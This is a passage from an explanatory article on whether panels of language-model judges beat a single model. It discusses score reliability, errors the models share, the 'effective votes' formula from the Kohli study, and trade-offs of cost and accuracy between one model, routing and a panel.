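A reliability of 0.8 requires four models for ranking and eight for absolute scores. The values for seven models are slightly higher than the averages in the study by Boustanifar and Mansouri, 0.84 for ranking and 0.72 for absolute scores, because a few much less reliable measures lowered those averages. For one of them, the share of specific words, seven models reached only 0.49 for ranking and 0.22 for absolute scores.

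A team can get part of the gain in absolute scores without a panel, by using one model and setting the pass mark to account for that model's severity. For such a team, the fairer comparison is between 0.52 and 0.88. Some of that improvement could also come from running one model several times, since the remainder includes chance.

Scores can be highly reliable and still wrong, because the formula counts everything the models agree on as a real difference between inputs, including errors they share. Suppose 10 of the 34.4 points are shared misjudgements unrelated to quality, which leaves 24.4 points of real differences. For ranking, real quality would then account for 24.4/66.6 = 37% of the variance in one model's scores and 24.4/39.0 = 63% of the variance in seven models' average scores. Adding more models could not raise this share above 24.4/34.4 = 71%.

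Studies with known answers confirm that shared errors limit panels severely. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people and calculated

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors),

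where k is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. On sentence pairs where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together.

Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 another, nine models that all choose the minority answer are counted as sharing an error, so errors may be less correlated when the right answer is clear. But the result was almost the same (2.0 independent votes) when the judges chose the better of two answers, a task on which panel accuracy reached 93%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found slightly more independence, with ten open models equivalent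 to 3.5 independent judges.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of Kohli's main set, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that the median of several judges was not clearly better than the most accurate judge on any of seven sets of graded answers.

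These comparisons are somewhat unfair to panels, because the researchers chose the best judge using the same answers they scored it on. A team doesn't have those results at the start. The nine judges in Kohli's main set averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. This fits earlier work by Verga and colleagues (2024), which favoured panels and, according to Kohli, compared them with an average judge. A panel is therefore useful to a team that doesn't know which model is best for its work, but much less useful once the team has found out.

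When the models produce lists of findings, the team can keep every finding any model reports instead of taking a vote. But in Song's experiment, the only alternative that mixing models clearly beat was running the weaker model twice, and someone has to sort through more false alarms.

| | One model | Routing | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | That of the best single model | Better if another model is reliably ahead on some task types | Verdicts better than an average member's, but rarely than the best member's; pooled findings catch more errors |
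| Cost | One call per input and one model to maintain | One call per input, several models to maintain, and an assignment to recheck after releases | One call per member for every input, and several models to maintain |
| Comparability | One scale until the model changes | Needs anchors, and disagreements about individual inputs remain | One scale until a member changes |
| Shared errors | A blind spot affects every input | A blind spot affects every input of a type | Members can catch each other's errors, except those they share |

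A team could have one model review every input and a second review only a random tenth, plus the fifth of inputs that score closest to the pass mark. If the two models cost the same, this adds at most 30% to the bill, whereas having both review everything would double it. A second opinion is most likely to change the decision on the close cases. The random tenth can reveal errors that the first model overlooks and the second doesn't, and it provides anchors if the team needs to put the two models' scores on one scale.
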